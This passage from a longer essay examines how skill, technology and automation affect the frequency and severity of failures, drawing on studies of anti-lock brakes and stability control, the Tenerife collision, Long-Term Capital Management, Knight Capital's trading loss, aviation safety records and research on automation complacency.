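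McCammon's data include only parties that had an accident. They exclude trained skiers who saw the warning signs and turned back, so the data cannot show whether training makes an average day in the mountains more or less dangerous. They do show that some highly trained people ignore the signs they have learned to look for, and that familiarity with a slope makes this more likely.

### Anti-lock brakes and stability control

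Equipment is easier to assign at random than skill. Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they usually shorten the stopping distance on wet roads. An analysis of German crashes predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a test of Wilde's theory in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, so that riskier drivers could not choose the better-equipped cars. The study used accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observations of behaviour from 1985 to 1986. Some types of crash became less common with anti-lock brakes and others more common, with no overall change. The drivers seemed less cautious on snow and ice, and the researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including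 paying less attention because they felt safer.

Evans notes that the crashes anti-lock brakes seemed to cause in the taxi study were milder than the ones they prevented. Total harm therefore probably fell, because the failure rate stayed the same while average severity went down. This makes the study weaker support for Wilde than it first appears.

Canadian insurance data show the opposite pattern. Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* cites an analysis in which cars with anti-lock brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% more expensive, leaving total cost almost unchanged (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00). This is the closest thing in the traffic evidence to a system that fails less often but does more damage each time. However, the average may have risen only because the brakes prevented mostly cheap crashes, without making any individual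 crash worse. An American insurance study found no change in either the number or the size of claims.

Evans's own analysis compared the 1991 versions of seven General Motors models, which lacked anti-lock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had them as standard. The newer cars were 32% less likely to run into the car in front on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, presumably because they stopped faster than the driver behind expected. Their risk of rolling over, relative to other crashes, was 39% higher. The last two estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 14 and 16 percentage points.

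American crash data raised a similar worry. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an earlier finding that anti-lock brakes reduced fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads by 24% but increased fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road by 28%. Risk compensation was one possible explanation. On a test track, drivers who had learned about anti-lock brakes and practised hard braking with them drove faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. Drivers who had learned about anti-lock brakes but had not practised did not drive significantly faster.

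To test whether this happened on real roads, Mazzae and colleagues measured the speed of passing cars at four sites on Ohio highways and used their number plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. Cars with the system were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a related telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had the system, so they were unlikely to have adapted to it. However, average highway speed does not measure drivers' attention or their caution on ice, and changes in both were part of the compensation in Munich.

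Some drivers may simply not benefit from anti-lock brakes. A study by Britain's Transport Research Laboratory found that accidents increased among older men and among women who drove cars with the brakes, even those who knew about the system. One suggested reason was that younger men could press the pedal harder. The problem in America also faded, and by 2000 a newer NHTSA analysis found that anti-lock brakes helped prevent most types of crash, including those where a car ran off the road.

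Electronic stability control (ESC) is the strongest evidence against full compensation. It detects when a car starts to skid and brakes individual wheels to keep it on the course the driver is steering. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* reports that it cuts the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half and of a fatal crash between vehicles by 20%. It cuts fatal single-vehicle rollovers by 72% in cars and 75% in SUVs. NHTSA estimates that ESC reduces single-vehicle crashes by 38% for cars and 56% for SUVs. It also found that ESC reduces fatal crashes of cars into fixed objects by 47%.

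All these figures come from real crashes, so they already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took. Severity seems to have fallen as well. In police records from seven American states, cars with stability control had about 41% fewer single-vehicle crashes of all kinds than otherwise identical models without it. If fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by 50%, the share of the remaining crashes that were fatal fell by about 15% (0.50/0.59 = 0.85). NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that the technology saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015, with a total of just over 7,000 for the five years.

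Drivers probably compensate so little for stability control because they rarely notice it. It does nothing until the car begins to slide, whereas better acceleration or brakes change how the car feels every day. Noticing cannot be the whole explanation, because people do notice seat belts, yet Evans estimated f for seat-belt laws at between −0.1 and 0.2. But a seat belt does not help anyone drive faster. People seem to compensate most when a change makes the task easier and they can feel the difference. Skill does both, so it should lead to more compensation than stability control does. A course that makes people feel more skilled than they are could do harm.

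### Tenerife: a captain nobody stopped

Confidence can also make mistakes more damaging by weakening other people's checks. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, an expert made a mistake that two colleagues could have caught.

On 27 March 1977 a bomb at the airport on Gran Canaria forced airliners to divert to Los Rodeos, a small airport on the neighbouring island of Tenerife. Two of them were Boeing 747s, one from the Dutch airline KLM and the other from Pan Am. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so both 747s had to taxi along the runway. Fog then came down, so the controllers could not see the runway, and the airport had no ground radar.

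The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, was head of the airline's 747 training. His first officer was an experienced pilot but had flown only about 95 hours in a 747, and the captain had examined him for his 747 qualification about two months earlier. The crew were also in a hurry because they would soon reach the legal limit on their working hours.

The errors built up over about a minute and a half:

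1. The captain lined up on the runway and began to open the throttles. The first officer pointed out that they did not yet have clearance from air traffic control. The captain stopped and told him to ask for it.
2. The controller gave them a route to follow after take-off, which was not permission to take off. While the first officer was still reading it back, the captain released the brakes and said that they were going.
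3. The first officer ended his message with an ambiguous phrase, that they were "now at take-off". The controller told them to stand by. At the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered with each other, so the KLM crew heard mostly a squeal.
4. The controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they had left the runway, and they said they would. This exchange was audible in the KLM cockpit. The flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and nobody raised the matter again.

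The KLM aircraft struck the Pan Am 747 about 13 seconds later. All 248 people on the KLM aircraft died, as did 335 of the 396 on the Pan Am aircraft.

The captain stopped when the first officer first challenged him, so he could be corrected. The second time, the first officer was busy with the radio, and objecting would have meant stopping the captain twice in two minutes. The engineer raised his doubt as a question and dropped it when the captain, the airline's leading 747 instructor, answered confidently. Either man might have insisted if the captain had been junior.

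The captain's expertise may also have contributed to the original mistake. He had recently spent much of his time training pilots in simulators, where the instructor also acts as the controller and pilots often take off without waiting for clearance. Spanish investigators concluded that the main cause was his decision to take off without clearance, while Dutch officials gave more weight to radio misunderstandings. The crew's deference to him could have contributed under either account, but neither shows that it was decisive. A less senior crew might have made the same mistake after hearing the same squeal.

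A broader 1994 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board offers some support for the role of rank. It reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain had been flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually take turns. One explanation is that first officers find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct first officers. Another is that captains keep the most difficult flights for themselves, in which case the cause would again be exposure. Airlines have since trained junior crew to speak up and captains to listen, and flying has become much safer, though for many other reasons as well.

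So many people died because two large aircraft carrying a total of 644 people collided, and the KLM aircraft had just taken on a heavy load of fuel. The captain's skill had little to do with the number of deaths. But airlines give their largest aircraft to their most senior pilots, so a senior pilot's mistakes put more people at risk.

### Long-Term Capital Management: small errors, multiplied

Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund that began trading in 1994. Its founder, John Meriwether, had run a very profitable trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for work on pricing options and other derivatives. After fees, investors earned about 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996.

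The fund looked for pairs of similar investments whose prices had moved slightly apart, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. If the prices converged, it made money whether markets rose or fell. The gaps were tiny, so the partners borrowed heavily to increase the profit. At the start of 1998 the fund had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and about $129 billion of assets, most of them bought with borrowed money.

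The ratio of assets to capital is called leverage:

leverage = assets / capital = 129 / 4.7 ≈ 27

A fund with leverage of 27 loses 27% of its capital when its assets fall 1% in value, and all of it when they fall about 3.7%. An investor who borrows nothing loses only 1% or 3.7% from the same falls. The fund could therefore be right more often than its rivals and still lose far more when it was wrong.

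Success had led the partners to raise the leverage. At the end of 1997 they returned $2.7 billion to outside investors, because they thought the fund had more capital than it could use well, but they did not shrink its positions to match. If they had kept the money, leverage would have been about 17. Banks relied on the partners' reputation, so they lent to the fund on unusually easy terms, asked for little extra collateral and did not insist on seeing its whole portfolio. Like the engineer at Tenerife, they had reason to doubt but trusted people who seemed to know better.

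In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and frightened investors around the world sold risky assets to buy safe ones. The fund had expected certain price gaps to narrow, but they widened. Its managers had expected a typical day's gain or loss of around $45 million, but on 21 August the fund lost about $550 million. By the end of the month its capital was down to $2.3 billion. Because its assets had hardly shrunk, its leverage ratio had risen to more than 50 without any new borrowing. Other firms had copied its trades and were selling too, which pushed prices further against it.

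By 23 September the fund had only about $400 million left. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a forced sale of all the fund's holdings would spread the losses, so it brought the fund's main creditors together. Fourteen banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The rescue used no public money, and the banks and brokers later made a modest profit as many of the price gaps closed.

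That recovery suggests that the partners were right about many of the prices. They misjudged how far the gaps could widen first and whether they could keep their positions until the gaps closed. With the extra $2.7 billion and the same positions, they would still have had about $3.1 billion on 23 September and might not have needed a rescue. This looks like risk compensation, because the partners used their greater skill at spotting small pricing errors to take larger positions with less capital to fall back on.

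### Able people or powerful posts?

At a workshop after a conference on global catastrophic risks, an unnamed participant said that the people who lead others into disaster are often the smartest, citing Long-Term Capital Management. Another replied that smart people may just be good at getting into powerful positions, so someone smart will usually be responsible when something goes wrong. A reviewer made much the same point in response to Charles Morris's remark about the very smartest people and the 2008 crisis.

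Ability itself may contribute to severe failures. Success on easy problems can make people overconfident about hard ones, and people who have always been told they are clever may assume they are also wise. Able people can also build things too complicated for anyone to repair. The computer scientist Brian Kernighan said that debugging is twice as hard as writing a program, so anyone who writes the cleverest program they can is not clever enough to debug it. Programmers object that this applies only to people who write everything before testing it, but the objection is weaker for hedge funds, which can rarely test a portfolio against a crisis before one arrives.

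A third view is that the people behind famous disasters were less able than they looked, and mainly had luck or good publicity. This may be true of some executives of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. It is hard to believe of Merton and Scholes, unless ability includes judging how much to stake on one's own calculations. The view is also risky, because it lets anyone dismiss the warning from a disaster by deciding that the people involved were not that clever.

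A list of disasters and who was in charge cannot show whether able people are more likely to cause them, because it leaves out everyone in similar posts who did not cause one. Suppose there are 1,000 powerful posts, very able people hold 900 of them, and 50 of the 1,000 end in disaster. If able people are responsible for 45 of the disasters, their rate is 5%, the same as everyone else's. If they are responsible for 40, they still account for 80% of the disasters, but their rate is 4.4%, against 10% for the others. The lower rate would be evidence that ability makes a post safer, even though able people caused most of the disasters.

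Separating the two explanations requires comparing people of different ability in the same post, with the same resources and limits. The bus-driver studies come close to this, and they suggest that ability reduces accidents when the task is fixed. In finance, a researcher could compare traders with equal borrowing limits and see whether those with higher test scores or better past results have fewer but larger losses. The overconfidence explanation predicts larger losses among the best performers, while the selection explanation predicts no difference in size. Records of the same people before and after promotion would also help. If their mistakes do much more damage in the new post but their decisions stay much the same, the increase comes from the post.

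Experimenters could test deference in a flight simulator by having captains make the same deliberate mistake in front of different crews, after telling some crews that the captain is a chief instructor and others that the captain is newly promoted. Any difference in how often the crews object would be due to reputation, since the captain's skill and the danger would be the same.

Such comparisons have a weakness, because ability helps determine which post a person gets and sometimes how large it is. Ordinary traders could not have borrowed $125 billion on the terms that Meriwether and his partners obtained, so comparing the partners only with people who had equal leverage would leave out part of the effect of their ability. The two participants at the workshop could therefore both be right. If the danger comes mainly from the post, limits on borrowing, or a rule that any crew member can stop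 a take-off, should apply to whoever holds the post. If it comes from overconfidence, people with excellent records need closer checks than their records seem to justify.

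## Scale, speed and tight links in technical systems

Long-Term Capital Management's losses built up over weeks, which gave the Federal Reserve Bank of New York time to bring its creditors together. A fault in a fast automated system can do most of its damage before anyone knows what is wrong. The harm depends on how often the system repeats the faulty action, how much each repetition costs and how long it takes to stop:

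harm = r × h × t

Here r is the number of faulty actions per minute, h is the harm each one does, and t is the number of minutes until someone or something stops them. More powerful systems tend to have a higher r or h. A faster computer sends more orders per minute, and a bigger aircraft carries more people per flight. If engineers double a system's speed and people take as long as before to notice a fault, the total harm doubles. If an automatic cut-off detects the fault instead, t may fall by a larger factor than r rises.

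Links between parts make matters worse, because one failure can cause others. Suppose each failure causes b further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to a total of

1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b)

failures, provided that b is less than 1. The total is 2 if b is 0.5 and 10 if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, failures can keep spreading until there is nothing left to damage. Tighter links can therefore make accidents much larger even if the first fault is no more common than before.

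### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that in some systems serious accidents are inevitable, however hard people try to prevent them. He called them "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. The systems at risk combine two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define roughly as follows:

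- Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned or expected, so that operators cannot see what is happening or cannot understand it at once.
- Tight coupling means that each part depends closely on many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest.

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow adds practical signs of tight coupling and complexity. In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A complex system has many feedback loops, and its operators have to rely on indirect readings. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so people may be unable to stop it from failing but can understand why it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse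 a bad decision. Perrow classed nuclear plants and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled.

At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong at once. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow thinks the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not taken a fresh look at the problem.

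Perrow distinguishes such "system accidents" from the much more common accidents caused by a failed component or a simple mistake. He puts several famous disasters in the second group, including Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. So the theory explains fewer of the worst disasters than its reputation suggests.

Bhopal did lead Perrow to the useful point that a system's worst possible accident can be far worse than its typical one. The American government later counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, but weren't because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. With only 17 cases, this record is still consistent with a chance of up to about 16% that any one such release turns into a catastrophe.

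Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow that some organisations run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and power grids, and called them high-reliability organisations. They credited this record to four things:

- leaders who put both safety and performance first, with agreement on this throughout the organisation
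- a culture that combines central control with freedom for people on the spot to decide
- constant learning from accidents and near misses
- redundancy, meaning spare equipment or people that can take over when others fail

Perrow doubted that an organisation could combine central and local control. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from people at the top, who can see the whole system, but complexity requires decisions from the operators closest to the problem, since only they can make sense of an odd interaction between small faults.

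Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides. Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley researchers, had proposed counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. An organisation that could fail at any second would pass this test even if it had an accident every day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. The organisations the Berkeley group studied were also not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's crew can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. The safety of these organisations therefore fits Perrow's theory quite well.

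That defence means no safety record could count against the theory if people decide how tightly coupled a system is only after they have seen its record. Perrow cites one study that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his theory, which is the kind of evidence the theory needs.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Redundancy can indeed backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. But engineers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify a design or loosen its links. And they can limit the harm from accidents without foreseeing every cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

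### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a mistake in a software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, traced the fault back nine years in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

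Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept trading indefinitely if it had been switched on.

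In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, which began sending orders without stopping. Staff searched for the cause while the router was still trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code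 from the seven healthy servers, but this switched on Power Peg there as well.

From 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

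The average loss per trade was only about $115, but the router made about 89,000 trades a minute. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have made 270 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $31,000, or probably less, because so few trades would hardly have moved prices. Twenty clerks would have lost about $620,000. A slower error might also go on for longer, but twenty clerks would need about 85 trading days to match the router's 4 million trades, and at least one of them would very likely notice the mistake before then.

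Knight could have avoided nearly all of the loss without slowing down. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. Its monitoring tool relied on a person to watch the screen and remember the limit. That person would have had more than three hours to react before the account reached $2 million at the clerk's pace, but had less than a second at the router's average pace. If losses had stayed in proportion to the size of the positions, an automatic limit could have stopped the router after a loss of perhaps $140,000. The SEC similarly concluded that, without suitable controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

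Knight had an earlier, smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Managers fixed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send faulty orders too. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

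The case shows how speed can make an error more severe. It cannot establish whether automated trading does more total harm than human trading, because that also depends on how many mistakes human traders would have made while handling a tenth of the American market.

### Aviation: bigger aircraft, fewer deaths

The Douglas DC-3, a 1930s airliner, carried about 21 passengers at roughly 200 mph. A Boeing 747 of 1970 could carry more than 350 at about 550 mph. Fully loaded and at cruising speed, the 747 had around 200 times the DC-3's kinetic energy. Larger aircraft made worse accidents possible. A collision between two DC-3s could not have killed as many people as the collision between two 747s at Tenerife. Airliner speeds have barely changed since 1970, except for Concorde, but there are far more flights.

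Flying has nevertheless become much safer. Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to the sociologist John Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of *Close Calls*. Large jets flew for about 78 million hours in 2025, or about 35 billion miles at an average of 450 mph. At the 1929 rate, they would have had about 35,000 fatal accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, only four of which involved jets.

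Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers large commercial jets since 1959, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union. It leaves out the crash of Air India flight 171 in June 2025, which killed 241 people on board, because officials had not yet categorized it. The last column includes that crash.

| | 1959–2015 | 2016–2025 | 2016–2025 with Air India 171 |
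|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (millions, approximate) | 713 | 285 | 285 |
| Fatal accidents | 614 | 31 | 32 |
| Fatal accidents per million flights | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Deaths on board | 29,319 | 1,115 | 1,356 |
| Deaths on board per million flights | 41 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Deaths on board per fatal accident | 48 | 36 | 42 |
| Share of all accidents that were fatal | 32% | 10% | 10% |

The improvement is also recent. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while the number of flights rose by 22%. By the break-even condition, the average fatal accident would have had to become about twice as deadly (1/(0.40 × 1.22) ≈ 2.05) for total deaths to stay the same. The split of flights between the two periods is an estimate from Boeing's regional accident counts and rates.

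The average fatal accident became less deadly than before 2016, partly because a larger share were cargo flights, which carry few people. On passenger flights alone, deaths per fatal accident fell from 59 to 44, or to 52 if Air India 171 is included. This drop may be chance, since the later period had only about 26 such accidents and one or two more crashes of full airliners could have erased it. But there is no sign of the rise that might be expected from the growth in aircraft size.

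Accidents as a whole have clearly become milder. Fuller reporting of small accidents could explain part of the drop in the share that were fatal. It is less likely to explain why, among accidents in which the aircraft was a total loss, the share with deaths fell from 51% to 30%. That figure is also imperfect, because owners sometimes scrap an old aircraft that they could have repaired.

IATA's figures, which also include turboprops, show the same trend. Fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA also estimates a passenger's risk of dying on a flight, weighting each accident by the share of people on board who died. This risk averaged 0.12 per million flights over 2021–2025. It was higher in 2025, at 0.17, mostly because of a small number of crashes. Air India 171 and a collision near Washington caused more than three-quarters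 of that year's 394 deaths on board. Total harm in aviation has fallen, but a few large accidents still cause most of it.

This record counts against Perrow's pessimism. He wrote that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". Over the last ten years, the jets that Boeing tracks have had a fatal accident about once every four months, and many of these accidents killed only a few people. In the same entry, Perrow accepted that flying was safer than being at home, so he may have underestimated how much further the accident rate could fall.

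### How aviation learned, and what it needed

Regulators expect an airliner's most critical systems to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. No test could show this in advance, because, as Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox*, a single test system would have to run for more than 114,000 years without failing. Boeing counts 1.97 billion flight hours for the whole jet fleet since 1959. By the 3/n rule, even a system that had never failed in all that time could still have a failure rate of one in about 650 million hours, which is above the regulators' limit.

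Redundancy closes part of the gap. If one component has a 0.0001 probability of failing during a flight, the probability that two independent ones both fail is 0.0001², or one in 100 million. But it is hard to make components independent. A flock of birds can hit both engines, and an exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft. If just 1% of failures have a cause that disables both components, the probability of losing both rises to about one in a million, a hundred times higher. Two copies of the same AI model that check each other's work could have the same problem, since they may miss the same errors.

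Engineers can add redundancy before any accident has happened. It lets a system survive the failure of a single component, and each of those failures gives engineers data. But they often don't discover that components share a cause of failure until something goes wrong in service.

That is why Downer attributes most of aviation's reliability to experience. Engineers study each failure, correct the design and change little else, so that old lessons still apply to new aircraft. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners. Certification also relies on experience, Downer argues. The regulator officially calculates a new aircraft's reliability from tests and models, but in practice it checks that the design is close to older ones and assumes it will be about as reliable.

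Most lessons come from small failures. Boeing's figures for 2016–2025 include 275 accidents without a death, about nine for every fatal one, and there were near misses as well. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX during its climb. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to the panel were empty, and inspectors then found badly bolted panels on other aircraft. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer takes the blowout as a sign that Boeing has become less willing to make the expensive, cautious choices that its record depended on. One incident is weak evidence for that, though he also cites the earlier 737 MAX crashes. If he is right, a company can get worse at learning from small failures while the accident rate still looks good.

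Investigators can also learn from fatal accidents. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in 1953 and 1954, killing everyone aboard, investigators found that cracks were forming at the corners of the rectangular windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Designers have used rounded windows ever since. Learning from such failures requires surviving evidence, investigators to examine it and an industry that can act on what they find.

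Investigators still miss many of these chances. IATA found that states had properly completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, at 19%, and the highest accident rate. But the former Soviet republics had the highest completion rate, at 81%, and an accident rate about twice the world average, so completing reports is not enough to make flying safe.

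Failures must also be repeatable, meaning that many similar machines keep running under similar conditions. Otherwise lessons from one machine have little bearing on the next, and there is no track record to use in certifying a new design. Concorde shared so little with other airliners that it could not benefit much from their history. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, a rate of 20 per million. Downer considers this proof that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. With a single crash, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 110 per million, and the low end is below the average for all jets before 2016.

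Nuclear reactors support his argument more strongly. There were only about 400 in 2011, of many different designs, and engineers often tailor each one to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts in other countries stressed how different their own reactors were. If they were right, their reactors were safe from those faults, but the experts also had less to learn from the accidents. Estimates of the historical rate of serious meltdowns range from one per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600, far higher than official assessments had predicted.

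Some safety measures can work without earlier failures to learn from, because they limit the harm whatever went wrong. Controllers can keep aircraft apart, and airports can clear rigid obstacles from the ends of runways. IATA says such obstacles have probably turned survivable accidents into fatal ones. Knight's $2 million limit could also have limited the harm if someone had connected it to the router.

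## Less supervision for systems that rarely fail

Knight Capital relied on a person to watch a screen and remember a limit. Almost thirty years earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such arrangements tend to fail. She noticed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it isn't, two jobs that become harder as the system gets better.

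Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too big to correct. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether those decisions are right.

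Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who has only watched for years may overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the correction. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm starts with almost no information. The plant is also likely to be behaving strangely then, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that early automated plants relied on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand and that their successors would never acquire.

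Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little for the risks involved because it has worked well so far. It is a separate problem from lost practice, since an operator who is out of practice can watch closely, notice a fault at once and still not know what to do.

### When checking less is reasonable

People should check a reliable system less than an unreliable one, up to a point. If a system fails on a share p of tasks, each failure does an average harm s, and a check catches a share c of failures before they do harm, then the check prevents an average of p × c × s of harm per task. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 90% of failures, and each failure wastes 100 minutes of work. If the system fails on 2% of tasks, the check saves 1.8 minutes per task and is worth doing. With a better system that fails on 0.2% of tasks, the check saves only about 11 seconds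 per task, which is less than the minute it takes.

But dropping the check uses up the whole gain in safety. With the old system, failures that slipped past the check cost 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2 minutes per task. With the new system and no check, they cost 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 minutes. In general, the number of undetected failures per task changes by a factor of

(p₂/p₁) × (1 − c₂)/(1 − c₁)

so giving up a check that caught nine failures in ten cancels a tenfold fall in the failure rate. Giving up a check that caught only one in ten raises undetected failures by just 11%.

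The calculation also depends on the severity of failures. If a few of the tasks could each destroy 100,000 minutes of work, checking those tasks would still save an average of three hours per minute of checking. Users who have seen only minor failures have little reason to treat those tasks differently, and they have few chances to learn otherwise when the system rarely fails.

### The lumberjack effect

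Engineering psychologists have tested whether more automation makes people worse at coping when it fails. They call this possible effect the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The amount of automation depends on how many stages of a task a machine takes over and how fully it does each one. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or carry out the treatment itself.

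In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

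| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

The first result is solid, but the others are less certain. The team used one-tailed tests, which test for a change only in the predicted direction. The result for failures had a p-value of 0.03, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.06. The workload result did not meet the team's own threshold. All but four of the experiments used students as participants.

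The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. People who still choose actions themselves may keep a better grasp of what is going on. However, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, and members of the same team ran both.

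Even if the effect is real, τ measures how consistently performance got worse, not by how much, so it does not give the severity ratio in the break-even condition. The experiments also compared different amounts of automation, not different failure rates. In practice, more automation often goes with fewer failures, because people hand over more work to systems they trust.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged the effect with a more realistic experiment. Licensed crews followed test procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear control room, using a computerised procedure system set to different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the crews handled failures no worse, and their workload did not change as the model predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier, following Charles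 Perrow, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results may not carry over.

The reply came from four researchers, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. The procedure system itself kept working, so nobody had to manage without it.
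- There was no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.
- The awareness test asked which readings mattered, and crews could know that without knowing what the readings currently were.
- When asked directly, the crews reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

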